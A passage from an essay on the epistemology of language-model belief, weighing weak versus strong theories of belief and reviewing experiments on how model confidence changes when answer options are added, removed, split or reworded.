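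Removing Melbourne from a quiz meets this requirement. Confidence in Canberra should rise from 0.60 to 0.706, then return to 0.60 when a fresh prompt asks the open question again. If it is 0.35 instead, the removal doesn't explain the drop. Two wordings of the open question might also yield 0.90 and 0.40. Both wordings allow every city as an answer, so the only reason to think the context has changed would be the answers themselves.

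A model that answers "Canberra" without qualification, then gives a figure of 60% when asked how sure it is, is easier to defend. The follow-up question raises the possibility of error, so a sensitivist can expect the model's credence to fall from 1. The same defence doesn't work well for a model that reports 95% when its output probability for Canberra is 60%, because asking how sure it is should raise more possibilities of error and so lower the figure. Clarke could also say that the 95% isn't a credence, since he warns against confusing credences with reported confidence or explicit judgements of probability. The model's credences would then be consistent, but its description of them would be false, and a user who relied on the 95% would be just as badly misled.

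## Belief as the best answer to a question

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.40 to Canberra being the capital of Australia, 0.35 to Sydney and 0.25 to all other cities together. If belief requires credence 1 among the alternatives the model takes seriously, the model doesn't believe that Canberra is the capital as long as Sydney is one of them. Rival views allow that it can believe this anyway, because they hold that belief requires very little confidence. On these views, it may be enough that Canberra is the model's best answer to the question of which city is the capital.

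### The case that belief is weak

This family of views draws heavily on *Belief is weak* by Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016). They reject the principle that believing something requires the same evidence as asserting it. In their view, thinking a claim likely is enough for believing it, but asserting it requires something closer to complete confidence.

Evidence for this view comes from how people use "think" and "believe". "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure" sounds fine, while "It's raining, but I'm not sure it is" sounds wrong. People readily say they believe a lottery ticket will lose, though many philosophers think they shouldn't flatly assert that it will. It sounds contradictory to say that Tim thinks it's raining but doesn't believe it, which suggests that believing is no stronger than thinking.

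They also appeal to negation. "I don't think she's coming" normally means "I think she's not coming", a shift linguists call neg-raising. This also happens with "want" and "advise" but not with "need", "command" or "is certain", so "think" and "believe" seem to belong with the weaker verbs. Clarke (2022), in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, points out that Rothschild now regards this argument as only suggestive.

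Horse races suggest that belief can be weaker still. If horse A has a 45% chance of winning and its two rivals have 28% and 27%, it's natural to say "I think A will win", although A will probably lose. *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing* (Holguín, 2022) gives a more extreme example. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets, one person holds ten and 990 others hold one each. If someone asks who you think will win, you can reasonably name the person with ten tickets, whose chance is 1%. A bigger lottery would make the chance even smaller, so Holguín concludes that no credence above zero is too low to rationally think something is true.

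### Whether assertion needs more

In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) accept that belief is weak and argue that assertion is no stronger. In one of their examples, Liam is 55% confident that John will bring Indian food to dinner. When Mark asks what John will bring, Liam can naturally answer, "He'll bring Indian." They also point out that "What do you think will happen?" is a normal way to prompt a flat statement. Someone who hears Liam's answer can report that Liam thinks John will bring Indian food, but not that Liam is certain.

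The main evidence against Mandelkern and Dorst's view is that "Miriam will lose, but I don't know she'll lose" sounds bad. The usual explanation is the knowledge norm, which forbids asserting what you don't know. Mandelkern and Dorst answer with the example of a game show contestant who says she knows only that the Seven Years' War started in the 1700s. When the host tells her to guess, she says "The war started in 1760." The guess is wrong (fighting in Europe began in 1756), but she broke no rule by making it or by saying that she didn't know. Yet she can't say "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did." Since each half is acceptable alone, the knowledge norm can't explain why the combination is unacceptable.

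Sentences about certainty support the same point. "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life on it" also sounds bad, and hardly anyone thinks we should assert only what we'd bet our lives on. Mandelkern and Dorst suggest that speakers must act as if they were certain while making an assertion, but not before or after. They concede that this rule only describes the pattern and that they can't say why it would exist. Their argument still weakens the case for a knowledge norm if the contestant's guess really is an assertion.

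### Guessing relative to a question

According to Holguín, to think that something is so is to guess it in answer to a question. He finds the evidence that thinking is the same as believing very strong, but leaves the matter open. A question partitions the possibilities, meaning that it divides them into answers that exclude each other and together cover every case.

Suppose horses A, B and C have chances of 40%, 35% and 25% of winning a race. The question "Who will win?" has three possible answers, and the best guess is A. "Will A win?" has only two, and the best guess is no, because A has a 60% chance of losing. So with the same credences, you can think that A will win relative to the first question and that A won't win relative to the second.

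Whether you should think horse A will win depends on the other horses' chances as well as its own, so this isn't a low threshold for belief. If the chances change to 45%, 50% and 5%, A is more likely to win than before, but you should no longer think it will, because B is now more likely to win. A rule based only on A's probability that let you think A will win at 40% would also let you think so at 45%.

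Holguín also defends closure, the principle that you may think whatever follows from what you think. Closure seems to fail in his example of a search for James Bond, who has a 40% chance of being in London and a 20% chance of being in each of Berlin, Frankfurt and Munich. London is the best guess about the city, which would put Bond in the United Kingdom, but Germany, at 60%, is the best guess about the country. Holguín answers that closure holds for each question separately and only seems to fail when we switch questions. Relative to the question about cities, you think that Bond is in London and therefore in the United Kingdom. Relative to the question about countries, you think that he is in Germany and therefore not in London.

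People don't seem to notice they are doing this. If someone answered "London" and then "Germany", her listeners would probably conclude that she thinks London is in Germany. Holguín accepts this as a problem for his view and compares it with the sentence "Ann can speak Finnish, but she can only speak English", which sounds contradictory even though Ann is able to learn Finnish and currently speaks only English.

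A guess can also be less specific. If horses A, B, C and D have a 35%, 30%, 20% and 15% chance of winning, you may answer "A", "A or B", "A, B or C" or "I don't know". You may not answer "A or C" if you have no view on A in particular, because that leaves out B, which is more likely to win than C. Holguín calls a guess cogent if every answer it includes is more probable than every answer it leaves out. Several guesses can be cogent at once, so two people with identical credences can think different things without either making a mistake. Holguín says that a person literally chooses among these guesses.

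### Calculating a belief from a partition

*A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief* (Jovićević 2025) replaces this choice with a calculation. The calculation uses a set of live possibilities, a probability distribution over them, a partition that divides them into answers, and a number *t*, which is at least 1 and is higher for more cautious believers. If one answer is more than *t* times as probable as any other, the believer accepts it. Otherwise she compares pairs of answers that are next to each other in probability, then triples, until one group is more than *t* times as probable as its rivals. If no group is, she has no belief beyond what her evidence already guarantees.

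In Jovićević's example, someone draws a marble at random from an urn with 45 blue, 30 green, 15 red and 10 yellow marbles. If *t* is 1, a believer asked about the colour should say blue, because 0.45 is greater than 0.30. If the question is whether the marble is blue, the partition has only two answers, and the believer should say "not blue", because 0.55 is greater than 0.45. If *t* is 1.5, blue no longer qualifies as the answer to the question about colour, because 0.45 isn't greater than 1.5 × 0.30. The pair "blue or green" has a probability of 0.75 and its rival "green or red" has 0.45. Since 0.75 is greater than 1.5 × 0.45 = 0.675, the believer believes only that the marble is blue or green.

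Holguín's definition of a cogent guess forbids believing that a fair coin landed heads, since heads isn't more probable than tails. Jovićević's account forbids this too, though he says that Holguín's allows it. The two accounts disagree about what you may believe when someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The chance that this happens on the first flip is 1/2, on the second 1/4, on the third 1/8 and so on. Jovićević's procedure allows you to believe that it took one flip or to have no view, but never to believe that it took at most three, which has a probability of 7/8. He replies that people who find the last belief reasonable are instead answering the yes-or-no question of whether three flips were enough. That is plausible, but Holguín's account allows the belief without this explanation.

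### Clarke's defence of strong belief

Clarke allows that people have a weak attitude of this kind, but he argues that it isn't the only ordinary notion of belief, because English has many ways to say what someone believes besides "think" and "believe". He found some by comparing translations of a verse in Paul's letter to the Romans, where translators use "hold", "maintain", "conclude" and other verbs for the same Greek word.

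Several of these phrases fail the tests for weakness. "Tim hasn't concluded that it's legal to turn right here" doesn't mean that Tim has concluded it's illegal, so there is no neg-raising. It also makes sense to say that Tim thinks the turn is legal but isn't satisfied that it is. The phrases don't require certainty either, since Tim can have concluded that the turn is legal without being certain. Clarke takes them to express a belief stronger than thinking something likely but weaker than being certain, which could be the kind of belief that assertion expresses.

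One might object that concluding something involves reasoning as well as believing it. Clarke replies that an ordinary concept can be complex. This is a fair reply, but it leaves two ordinary attitudes that could be called belief, and a model might have one of them about Canberra without the other.

He also doubts the evidence from sentences that start with "I think". Such sentences often work as hedges, and a hedge can be acceptable because of what it implies, even if it is literally false. In his example, the congressman Thaddeus Stevens supposedly told Abraham Lincoln that Simon Cameron "would not steal a red-hot stove". This implied that Cameron would steal anything else, and it would still have been a good remark if Cameron had been willing to steal the stove. Similarly, "I think it'll rain" may be a good way to express weak support for rain even if the speaker doesn't believe it will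 rain.

Clarke recalls a baseball podcast on which one host gave probabilities for what a young player would do in his first time at bat. The other host guessed a walk, which wasn't the most likely result. Clarke can persuade himself that guessing adds nothing to the probabilities, or that any guess is fine, but not that only the most likely guess is rational. He notes that there is little evidence about how people make and judge guesses. Until there is more, the weak view is better supported as an account of what people usually mean by "I think" than as a rule about what they ought to think.

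### Two questions for one model

The model at the start of this section has the same probabilities as Holguín's three-horse race. If a user asks which city is the capital, the model should answer "Canberra", because 0.40 is greater than 0.35. If the user asks whether the capital is Canberra, the model should answer "no", because 0.60 is greater than 0.40. The "no" is false, but both answers fit the same distribution, so their conflict needn't show that the model's credences have changed.

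On Jovićević's account, the pair of answers also depends on how cautious the model is:

| Caution (*t*) | Which city is the capital? | Is it Canberra? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Canberra | No |
| 1.2 | Canberra or Sydney | No |
| 1.4 | No view | No |
| 1.6 | No view | No view |

At 1.4, the model has no view about which city is the capital but still believes that it isn't Canberra. This is less odd than it looks, since most of us could have no view about which horse will win a large race but still believe that any particular horse will lose.

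The defence works only if the leading answer has a probability below 0.5, which an experimenter can check. If the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.60, it should answer "Canberra" to one question and "yes" to the other, and a "no" would be a real inconsistency or a fault in the measurement. The defence also does not cover a model that answers "Sydney" when asked which city. With random sampling, this model would do so about 35 times in 100. By Holguín's standard those answers are irrational guesses, though Clarke's podcast example suggests judging them more leniently.

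The two answers can mislead even when they are consistent. A user who hears "Canberra" and then "no" will probably think the model has changed its mind. "Probably not, though no other city is more likely" would be a better second answer, because it shows the user how both answers can be true.

### Telling a new credence from a new answer

On the weak view, moving from one question to the other changes the model's answer but leaves its credence in Canberra at 0.40. According to sensitivism, if both answers express outright beliefs, the model's credence in Canberra must be 1 when it says "Canberra", because it is ignoring every other city, and 0 when it says "no". But a sensitivist could also say that both answers are guesses and the model has no outright belief either way, so its credence can stay at 0.40. Finding a stable credence therefore wouldn't refute sensitivism, but it would show that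 a change of live alternatives isn't needed to explain the answers.

To find out whether the question changes the model's credence or only its answer, an experimenter needs a measure of confidence that doesn't depend on the answer. She could put one of the two questions in a fresh conversation and, before the model answers, ask it to plan a visit to Australia's parliament with refundable hotel bookings. A model with a credence of 0.40 in Canberra has reason to keep a room in Sydney as well. If it makes the same cautious plan after either question, the question changes only the answer. If it books only Canberra after the question about cities and drops Canberra after the yes-or-no question, its credence has probably changed. The plan should come first because a model that has already written "Canberra" may stick to it merely to match the earlier text.

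A larger experiment could compare the model's reversals with its probabilities across many questions. The weak view predicts reversals when the leading answer's probability is below 0.5 and none when it is above. If reversals were just as common at 0.80, the change of partition wouldn't explain them. But the predicted pattern wouldn't prove that the model has weak beliefs, since a program that picks the most probable answer to each question would produce it too.

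A question can also change a credence without removing any alternatives. Jovićević mentions an example from Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, which he sets aside because his account holds credences fixed. Someone trying to name an English word that ends in "-mt" may give "dreamt" a low credence, but be certain when asked whether "dreamt" ends in "-mt", because the second question supplies the word she couldn't recall. A model might likewise give Canberra 0.40 in answer to the open question, but give "yes" 95% of the combined probability of "yes" and "no" when asked about Canberra directly. Regrouping the same probabilities can't produce that result. Ignoring other cities can't easily explain it either, since "no" covers all of them. The ratio test for removed alternatives wouldn't apply, because nothing has been removed.

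### Forced answers, hedges and the option to abstain

Many tests require a model to pick one city or one letter. Whether its answer is an assertion depends partly on how we classify the game-show contestant's guess. Mandelkern and Dorst are happy to call her guess a "saying" instead, but they challenge anyone who thinks that assertion proper is strong to distinguish the two without simply stipulating that assertions obey stricter norms. One possible difference is whether the speaker was free to decline. The contestant wasn't, and everyone knew it. That seems to reduce her commitment, and it would be unfair to ask her "How do you know?" On a commitment account of assertion, a forced answer is therefore at most a weak assertion, and it is safer to treat it as a guess. It shows which option the model ranks highest, but not that the model would have offered that option unprompted.

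An unhedged answer is more informative when the speaker could have hedged. According to Mandelkern and Dorst, "I think the bank is open" suggests that the speaker doesn't know, while "The bank is open" leaves it possible that she does. When someone urgently needs to deposit a cheque, an unsure speaker should therefore say "I think". Similarly, if a model has a credence of 0.40 in Canberra and could say "I think it's Canberra", saying "It's Canberra" may mislead a user who is relying on the answer. If the prompt required a one-word answer, we can't infer anything about the model's confidence from the lack of a hedge.

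A speaker can also hedge after making a claim. "The war started in 1760. I don't know if that's right" is acceptable as two sentences, although joining them with "but" makes them sound wrong. By the same standard, a model doesn't contradict itself if it answers "Canberra" and then, when asked how sure it is, reports 40% confidence. On the view of Hawthorne and colleagues, the model may still have been wrong to answer without a hedge, because it believed the claim but wasn't entitled to assert it.

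Letting the model abstain brings in a further choice, between being specific and being right. Jovićević sets out a formula for this from another paper by Dorst and Mandelkern, *Good Guesses*. The value of an answer *p* is:

$$V(p) = \pi(p) \times J^{\,e/n}$$

Here π(*p*) is the answer's probability, *n* is the number of possible answers and *e* is the number that *p* rules out. *J* is at least 1 and measures how much the speaker cares about being informative. With Canberra, Sydney and "other" as the three possible answers, "Canberra" rules out two, "Canberra or Sydney" rules out one and "I don't know" rules out none:

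| Value placed on informativeness (*J*) | "Canberra" | "Canberra or Sydney" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 1.62 | 1 |

The best answer changes from "I don't know" to "Canberra or Sydney" and then to "Canberra", though the probabilities are the same in every row. A test that requires a single city as the answer would get "Canberra" in all three cases and would not show the difference.

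Abstaining also doesn't prove that the model has no opinion. Ghosh and colleagues used a scoring rule that makes answering worthwhile only above a credence of two-thirds. Under that rule, a model could think, in the weak sense, that the capital is Canberra and still be right to abstain.

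## Experiments that change which answers are in view

When a model is asked for the capital of Australia, the question can be left open or limited to Canberra and Sydney. If limiting it only removes the other cities, the ratio of the model's confidence in Canberra to its confidence in Sydney should stay the same. Researchers have turned open questions into multiple-choice ones, added and removed options, and split one possibility into several. Few of them were studying belief, and most recorded accuracy or calibration but not this ratio.

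### From an open question to a list of options

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, put about 8,000 factual questions to nine models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama. In one condition, the model answered freely and stated its confidence. In the other, it chose from four options, the correct answer and three plausible wrong ones that GPT-4o-mini had written, and again stated its confidence. The questions came from three sets of different difficulty:

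| Model and question set | Right, free answer | Right, four options | Calibration error, free answer | Calibration error, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA (hard) | 35% | 73% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SimpleQA (hard) | 6% | 45% | 0.799 | 0.367 |
| GPT-4o, FaVIQ (medium) | 56% | 81% | 0.315 | 0.036 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA (easy) | 90% | 96% | 0.071 | 0.083 |

The list greatly improved calibration on the harder questions, but mostly by raising accuracy. A list contains the right answer, so a model can recognise it or reach it by elimination, even if it couldn't produce the answer unaided. If GPT-4o had known 35% of the SimpleQA answers and guessed the rest, it would have scored about 51%, well below the 73% it achieved.

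GPT-4o's confidence seems to have changed much less. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error, so its average confidence on SimpleQA was at most 77% with the list. For free answers it was probably about 80%, assuming the model was overconfident at every level. The exact number depends on how the calculation treats the 8% of questions that GPT-4o didn't really attempt.

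On TriviaQA, the calibration errors of GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo rose slightly when they were given the list of options. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated the models' confidence on questions that were already easy. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o got 95.6% of these questions right, so even if it had claimed 100% confidence every time, its error would have been only 0.044. The measured error was 0.083, so the model must have been underconfident in some cases.

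A change in live alternatives could explain part of these results, but we can't tell from this design whether it does. Removing rivals should raise confidence in an answer that stays on the list. But when a model's free answer was wrong, that answer may not have been on the list, and the model then had to pick something else, perhaps with less confidence. The averages combine both kinds of case. The ratio test would also need a probability for each of the four options, and the models stated their confidence only in the one they chose.

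In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked five models either how uncertain the question was as a whole or how confident they were in their answer. On open-ended questions, the models' uncertainty about the question was better calibrated than their confidence in their answer, but on multiple-choice questions the reverse was true. For GPT-4o on one multiple-choice set, the calibration error was 0.089 for uncertainty and 0.036 for confidence. Zong and colleagues think this is because a model can eliminate options from a short list and so judge one answer precisely, even if the question as a whole is uncertain.

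That explanation fits the idea of live alternatives quite well. But the open-ended and multiple-choice questions came from different datasets, so topics and difficulty changed along with the format. The pattern wasn't uniform either, since GPT-4o's uncertainty was the better calibrated of the two on a set of yes-or-no questions (0.079 against 0.103). A fair comparison would ask the same questions in both formats, as Chhikara did, and record how confidence was divided among the options.

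### Adding or removing one option

The ratio test has an older counterpart in the theory of choice, called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Whether someone prefers tea to coffee, and by how much, shouldn't depend on whether the menu also lists juice. People often violate this requirement. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested whether Jev, a commercial decision model, meets it. A decision model reads a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without writing a reply.

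Most of the texts were requests to a bank or a voice assistant, and Jev had to choose the label for what the customer wanted. For each text, the experimenters took the right label and the strongest wrong alternative, and measured the odds between them. They then added a third label and measured the same odds again. They averaged over different orders of the options, and repeated every measurement so they could subtract the random variation between identical calls. They had registered their hypotheses and analysis beforehand, which makes it harder to find an effect by trying many analyses.

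Every kind of added option changed the odds. Even an unrelated news topic, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically multiplied or divided them by about 1.2. That change would turn odds of 2.4 to 1 for Canberra over Sydney into 2.9 to 1 or 2.0 to 1. Accuracy was 85.5% with two options and between 85.3% and 86.1% with three, so the model doesn't seem to have gained useful evidence from the extra option. The shifts come only from texts where both labels had at least 5% of the probability, about a quarter of the total.

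The effect grew with the length of the list. With 255 options, most of them unrelated to the text, the typical change was a factor of 2.8, and accuracy over all texts fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. Adding up to 128 unrelated yes-or-no questions to the same call made almost no difference, so the shift depends on the list of answers rather than on how much else is in the call.

One of the added options was a paraphrase of the wrong label. Before the addition, the right label had an average probability of 0.656 and the wrong one 0.344, a ratio of 1.9 to 1. Afterwards, the right label had 0.640, the original wording of the wrong label 0.236 and the paraphrase 0.124. If we count both wordings of the wrong label as one answer, the ratio is almost unchanged at 1.8 to 1. If we compare only the two original labels, it rises to 2.7 to 1, which looks like a clear failure of the ratio test. Anyone running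 the test needs to group answers by meaning first, or a split between two phrasings will look like a change of confidence.

Rajput and colleagues ran the same test on two other systems. The table shows the typical factor by which one added option changed the odds:

| System | How it scores the options | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | Each one separately | 1.01 to 1.03 |
| Jev | Not public | 1.2 to 1.7 |
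| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | All of them listed in the prompt | 2.0 to 3.0 |

Kev-4B passes almost perfectly, but only because it scores each option independently of the others and then divides by the total, which always preserves ratios. Passing is therefore no evidence that a system ignores some possibilities and reasons coherently about the rest. The Qwen result is the closest thing to a ratio test on an ordinary language model. But Qwen is a small base model, and between the two original labels it picked the right one only 55% of the time, so its probabilities may not reflect much knowledge of the answers.

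The experimenters also asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option. Adding options then changed the ratios by no more than about 2%, but the option with the highest "yes" probability was right 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's choice from the list. Comparing the options evidently helps Jev find the right one. If that is also true of chat models, the most stable measure of a model's credence won't always be the most accurate.

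*Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and R, 2026) repeated the test on Laya, an open decision model, with lists of up to 35 options. Each longer list contained all the options in the shorter ones. Each time the list doubled, the odds of the right answer against a fixed rival rose by a factor of 1.3 to 7.9, depending on the questions and the version of the model. With Jev, long lists of unrelated options had shifted the odds away from the right answer, so the effect doesn't always run in the same direction. Another language model both wrote and labelled Laya's texts.

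Removing an option gives similar results. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) used lists with at least two correct options and removed the one the model gave the highest probability. On one question set, rescaling the original probabilities predicted that Jev would give the next correct option an average of 0.80, but Jev gave it 0.67. On another set, the prediction for GPT-6 Luna Decisions, OpenAI's decision model, was 0.40 and the result was 0.49. Other combinations of model and question set came within 0.01 of the prediction. These are averages, so large shifts in opposite directions on individual questions could have cancelled out.

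Li and Chen (2026) report an apparently opposite result in *JevCascade*. They took a decision model's probabilities for a full list of options, deleted the options missing from a shorter list, and predicted that the model would choose the highest-ranked option left. For six families of decision models, this usually predicted accuracy on the shorter list to within a few points. The errors were larger, up to 14 points for one small model, when the shorter list consisted of the options the model had favoured. For two chat models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the errors ranged from 1.6 to 15.8 points, although these predictions were from one list of 15 options to another.

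These findings don't contradict the ones about Jev. If Canberra goes from 2.4 to 9 times as probable as Sydney, it still comes first, so a method that predicts only which answer comes first would still be correct.

An observation about survey questions suggests that language models can change even more than this. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example, with illustrative figures, of a model asked how important family is in its life. With "not at all important" among the options, the model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Without that option, it might give them 75% and 15%, so the ratio falls from 12:1 to 5:1. Removing an option and rescaling can only raise the shares of the remaining options, yet the share for "very important" fell. A question about values has no correct answer against which to check whether the change was an improvement.

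Nobody seems to have run the ratio test on a chat model's answers to factual questions. The evidence from decision models and one small base model counts against the idea that a list only removes alternatives, but it doesn't refute Clarke's theory, which allows conditional credences to differ from the ratio.

### Lists that leave out the right answer

When a model assigns probabilities to a list of options, each probability is conditional on the list. This matters most when none of the options is correct. Munot gave three decision models lists with no correct option and found that their average confidence in the chosen option was between 0.49 and 0.87. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, a probability of 0.8 may mean only that the option is much better than the others, without expressing a belief that it is correct.

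Adding "none of the above" lets a model reject all the other options. When those options were obviously wrong because they came from unrelated questions, the three models chose "none of the above" 93% to 100% of the time. They chose it only 7% to 37% of the time on legal cases in which the court had found no violation and the other options were plausible articles of the European Convention on Human Rights.

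Chat models have had trouble with this too. *Instruction Boundary* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on multiple-choice questions with the right answer removed. Even when the instructions covered the possibility that no option was suitable, the models recognised this in only 5% to 29% of cases. The study didn't measure confidence, so we can't tell from it whether the models believed their answers or chose the least bad option because they thought they had to choose one.

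### Questions with several right answers

In the examples so far, two different answers to the same question usually can't both be right. But if we ask a model to name an Australian city with more than a million people, it could answer Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Perth or Adelaide and be right each time. If it knows all five and picks among them evenly, each will appear in 20% of its replies. An experimenter who treats that frequency as a credence will conclude that the model is very unsure about Sydney.

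Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, measured this effect on 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers. The questions used the same templates, such as a request to name someone who won a given award, with a longer or shorter range of years. The researchers tried 15 ways of measuring confidence on models from four families. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

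| Measure | One right answer | Six right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| Stated confidence | 94.8% | 92.3% |
| Probability of "true" for its own answer | 79.2% | 75.4% |
| The same, after seeing several candidate answers | 88.1% | 87.8% |

Accuracy rose by 14 percentage points while agreement fell by 15. Agreement fell by only 6 points for the 8B model of the same series, probably because it had learned fewer of the right answers and so had fewer options.

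The fall comes mostly from using the share of replies as a measure of credence. Measures based on whether a single answer is true fell much less. The new alternatives didn't make the model less sure, since Sydney and Melbourne can both have more than a million people. The questions also changed between conditions, so there was no fixed pair of answers whose ratio could be compared.

Wang and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of the different answers a model gives. This works for the Australian cities example, where several answers can be right together, but makes less sense when only one can be right. Adding 0.60 for Canberra and 0.25 for Sydney gives 0.85, which may be some evidence of whether the model can answer the question but isn't its credence in either answer.

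Decision models divide their probability among right answers very unevenly. In one of Munot's examples, the models were told to choose every passage that supports the answer to whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older. Two of the ten passages were needed, one with each player's date of birth. All three models gave more than 0.90 to Rubin's passage and less than 0.10 to Sharapova's. Munot also offered the models five identical copies of a correct option, labelled only with random codes. Each copy should have received 0.20, but the gap between the highest and the lowest averaged 17 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model and the questions. Two of the models chose the first copy between 76% and 98% of the time. Since the copies have the same content, their positions in the list must be responsible.

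The last row of the table of Llama's results draws on a 2022 experiment in which Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked models to judge whether one of their own answers was true. The models judged better after seeing several of their other answers to the same question. Those extra answers are also evidence, so the improvement may not show that considering more alternatives improves a belief. If four out of five are "Canberra", the list shows which answer the model tends to give.

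Wang and colleagues later found that showing Llama candidate answers raised its average confidence from 79% to 88% on questions with a single right answer, although it had got only 48% of them right. If the candidates had mainly made rival answers seem possible, confidence should have fallen. The improvement found in 2022 was in telling right answers from wrong ones, so the two findings are compatible.

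### Dividing a possibility into parts

People tend to find a possibility more probable when someone spells out what it includes. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with support theory, according to which people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, and the judged probability of A over B is:

$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

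If "Canberra" has a support of 6 for someone and "some other city" has 4, she judges Canberra 60% probable. When the alternative becomes "Sydney, Melbourne or some other city", she thinks of reasons for each part, and their supports might be 3, 2 and 1. The alternatives now have a total support of 6, so her probability for Canberra falls to 50%, even though the two descriptions cover the same cities. This is called the unpacking effect. The theory also predicts that the probabilities people give a claim and its negation will sum to about 1, while their separate judgements of three or more exclusive possibilities will sum to more than 1.

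A sensitivist could say that Sydney and Melbourne weren't live possibilities until the longer description mentioned them, so her credences changed with the context and she made no mistake.

In their September 2026 test of the probability axioms, Li and colleagues looked for both patterns in Jev and Qwen3.8-27B. They used 160 items, each with three labels of which exactly one applied. In most items, the task was to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When they asked separately whether each label was correct, Jev's three answers summed to 1.14 on average. Qwen3.8-27B's answers didn't show this excess. In 196 of 480 cases, its token probabilities favoured "no" both for a statement and for its negation. Neither system showed the unpacking effect, in which "either X or Y" gets more probability than "not Z".

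A change in which answers were in view can't easily explain Jev's 1.14, because every question began with the same paragraph, which defined all three labels and said that exactly one applied. The lack of an unpacking effect also doesn't show that models are immune to it, since "either X or Y" named only labels that the paragraph had already defined. A better test would ask an open question and name the neglected possibilities in only one version.

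When Jev divided its probability among the three labels in a single question, the probability for each label differed from its separate yes-or-no answer by 0.09 on average. The study's checks don't use correct answers, so they can't show which format is more accurate. They also compare only sums, not the ratios between labels. The sum of 1.14 could come from three figures that are all too high by the same factor, which would leave the ratios intact, or from one figure that is much too high.

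There is a simpler explanation for sums above 1, which doesn't involve ignored possibilities or changes of context. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) attributes the pattern in people to random noise in recall. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, favour a related account, in which a reasoner estimates a probability from a few samples and combines them with a prior centred on one-half. In this account, an event with an underlying probability of *p* receives an average estimate of:

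$$(1 - 2b)\,p + b$$

The number *b* measures how strongly estimates are pulled towards one-half. If *k* exclusive possibilities cover every case, their underlying probabilities sum to 1, so their estimates sum to:

$$(1 - 2b) + kb = 1 + (k - 2)b$$

The sum is 1 for two possibilities and 1 + *b* for three. The excess over 1 grows as we divide the possibilities more finely, even though the underlying probabilities are coherent.

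Zhu and Griffiths found deviations of this kind in the probabilities stated by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. For example, they asked for the probability that a random day in England in 2025 would be cold, that it would be rainy but not cold, and that it would be cold or rainy. The first two figures should sum to the third, but a pull towards one-half would make their sum exceed it by *b*, and the models' errors followed the same pattern as people's. The larger models were more coherent, though none was fully coherent. The results couldn't distinguish such a pull from random noise.

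The same account doesn't fit Jev. A value of 0.14 for *b* would explain why its three labels summed to 1.14, but then a label and its negation should have summed to 1, and their sum averaged 1.05. Jev seems to have overrated the statement that a particular label applied without underrating its negation. The account also fails for Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities, where a statement and its negation summed to only 0.74 on average.

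### Dividing a population into groups

An experimenter can also split the population in a question into groups. Suppose a model estimates that 60% of adults in a town support a new railway line. When asked about age groups separately, it estimates 70% support among adults under 40 and 35% among the rest. If 40% of the adults are under 40, these answers imply that overall support is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 35% = 49%. The law of total probability requires this figure to match the direct estimate of 60%.

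*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* tested this by repeatedly dividing a population in two, asking models about each group and recombining the answers. Mismatches between the recombined and direct answers were widespread, even in leading models. In a more detailed study of prompts that describe a particular kind of person, the recombined estimates were often closer to data from real people than the direct estimates were. The paper calls this the macro fallacy. The models apparently had information about the groups that they didn't use when they answered for the whole population.

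So the division often improved accuracy, which distinguishes it from a mere change in which possibilities count. It also isn't a ratio test, because no answer disappeared and both estimates cover the whole population. Both are estimates of how common something is, and a model can be confident or unsure about any such figure. To explain the gap by live alternatives, one would have to say that the direct question leaves some groups out of view. An experimenter could check this by testing whether the model's estimate for the whole town is close to its estimate for one group, such as the over-40s, and whether just mentioning the other group changes the estimate for the town.

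## Experiments that change the wording but keep the answers fixed

Removing Melbourne from a quiz about Australia's capital also changes the text of the prompt, which might itself affect the model's confidence. Suppose confidence in Canberra rises from 0.60 to 0.80 when the quiz offers only Canberra and Sydney. Removing the other cities and rescaling the remaining probabilities would account for a rise to 0.706. To find out whether the wording explains the rest, the experimenter needs a control that changes the wording but keeps the possible answers the same. If rewording alone can move confidence by 0.20, she can't assume that any of the rise came from the change of alternatives.

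### Possibilities that no option mentions

A sensitivist can reply that a change in the model's credences needn't be an inconsistency, because the live alternatives may change even when the listed answers don't. Adding "Some countries have more than one capital" to the question doesn't remove any city, but it may lead the model to give some probability to the question having no single right answer. Suppose the model had given Canberra 0.60, Sydney 0.25, Melbourne 0.10 and other cities 0.05. If it now gives the new possibility 0.20 and reduces the rest in proportion, Canberra falls to 0.48 and Sydney to 0.20.

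In this example, Canberra is still 2.4 times as probable as Sydney. If the experimenter measures only the listed cities and divides each city's probability by their total, every figure is the same as before. Adding an unlisted possibility in this way therefore can't explain a shift from one listed answer to another.

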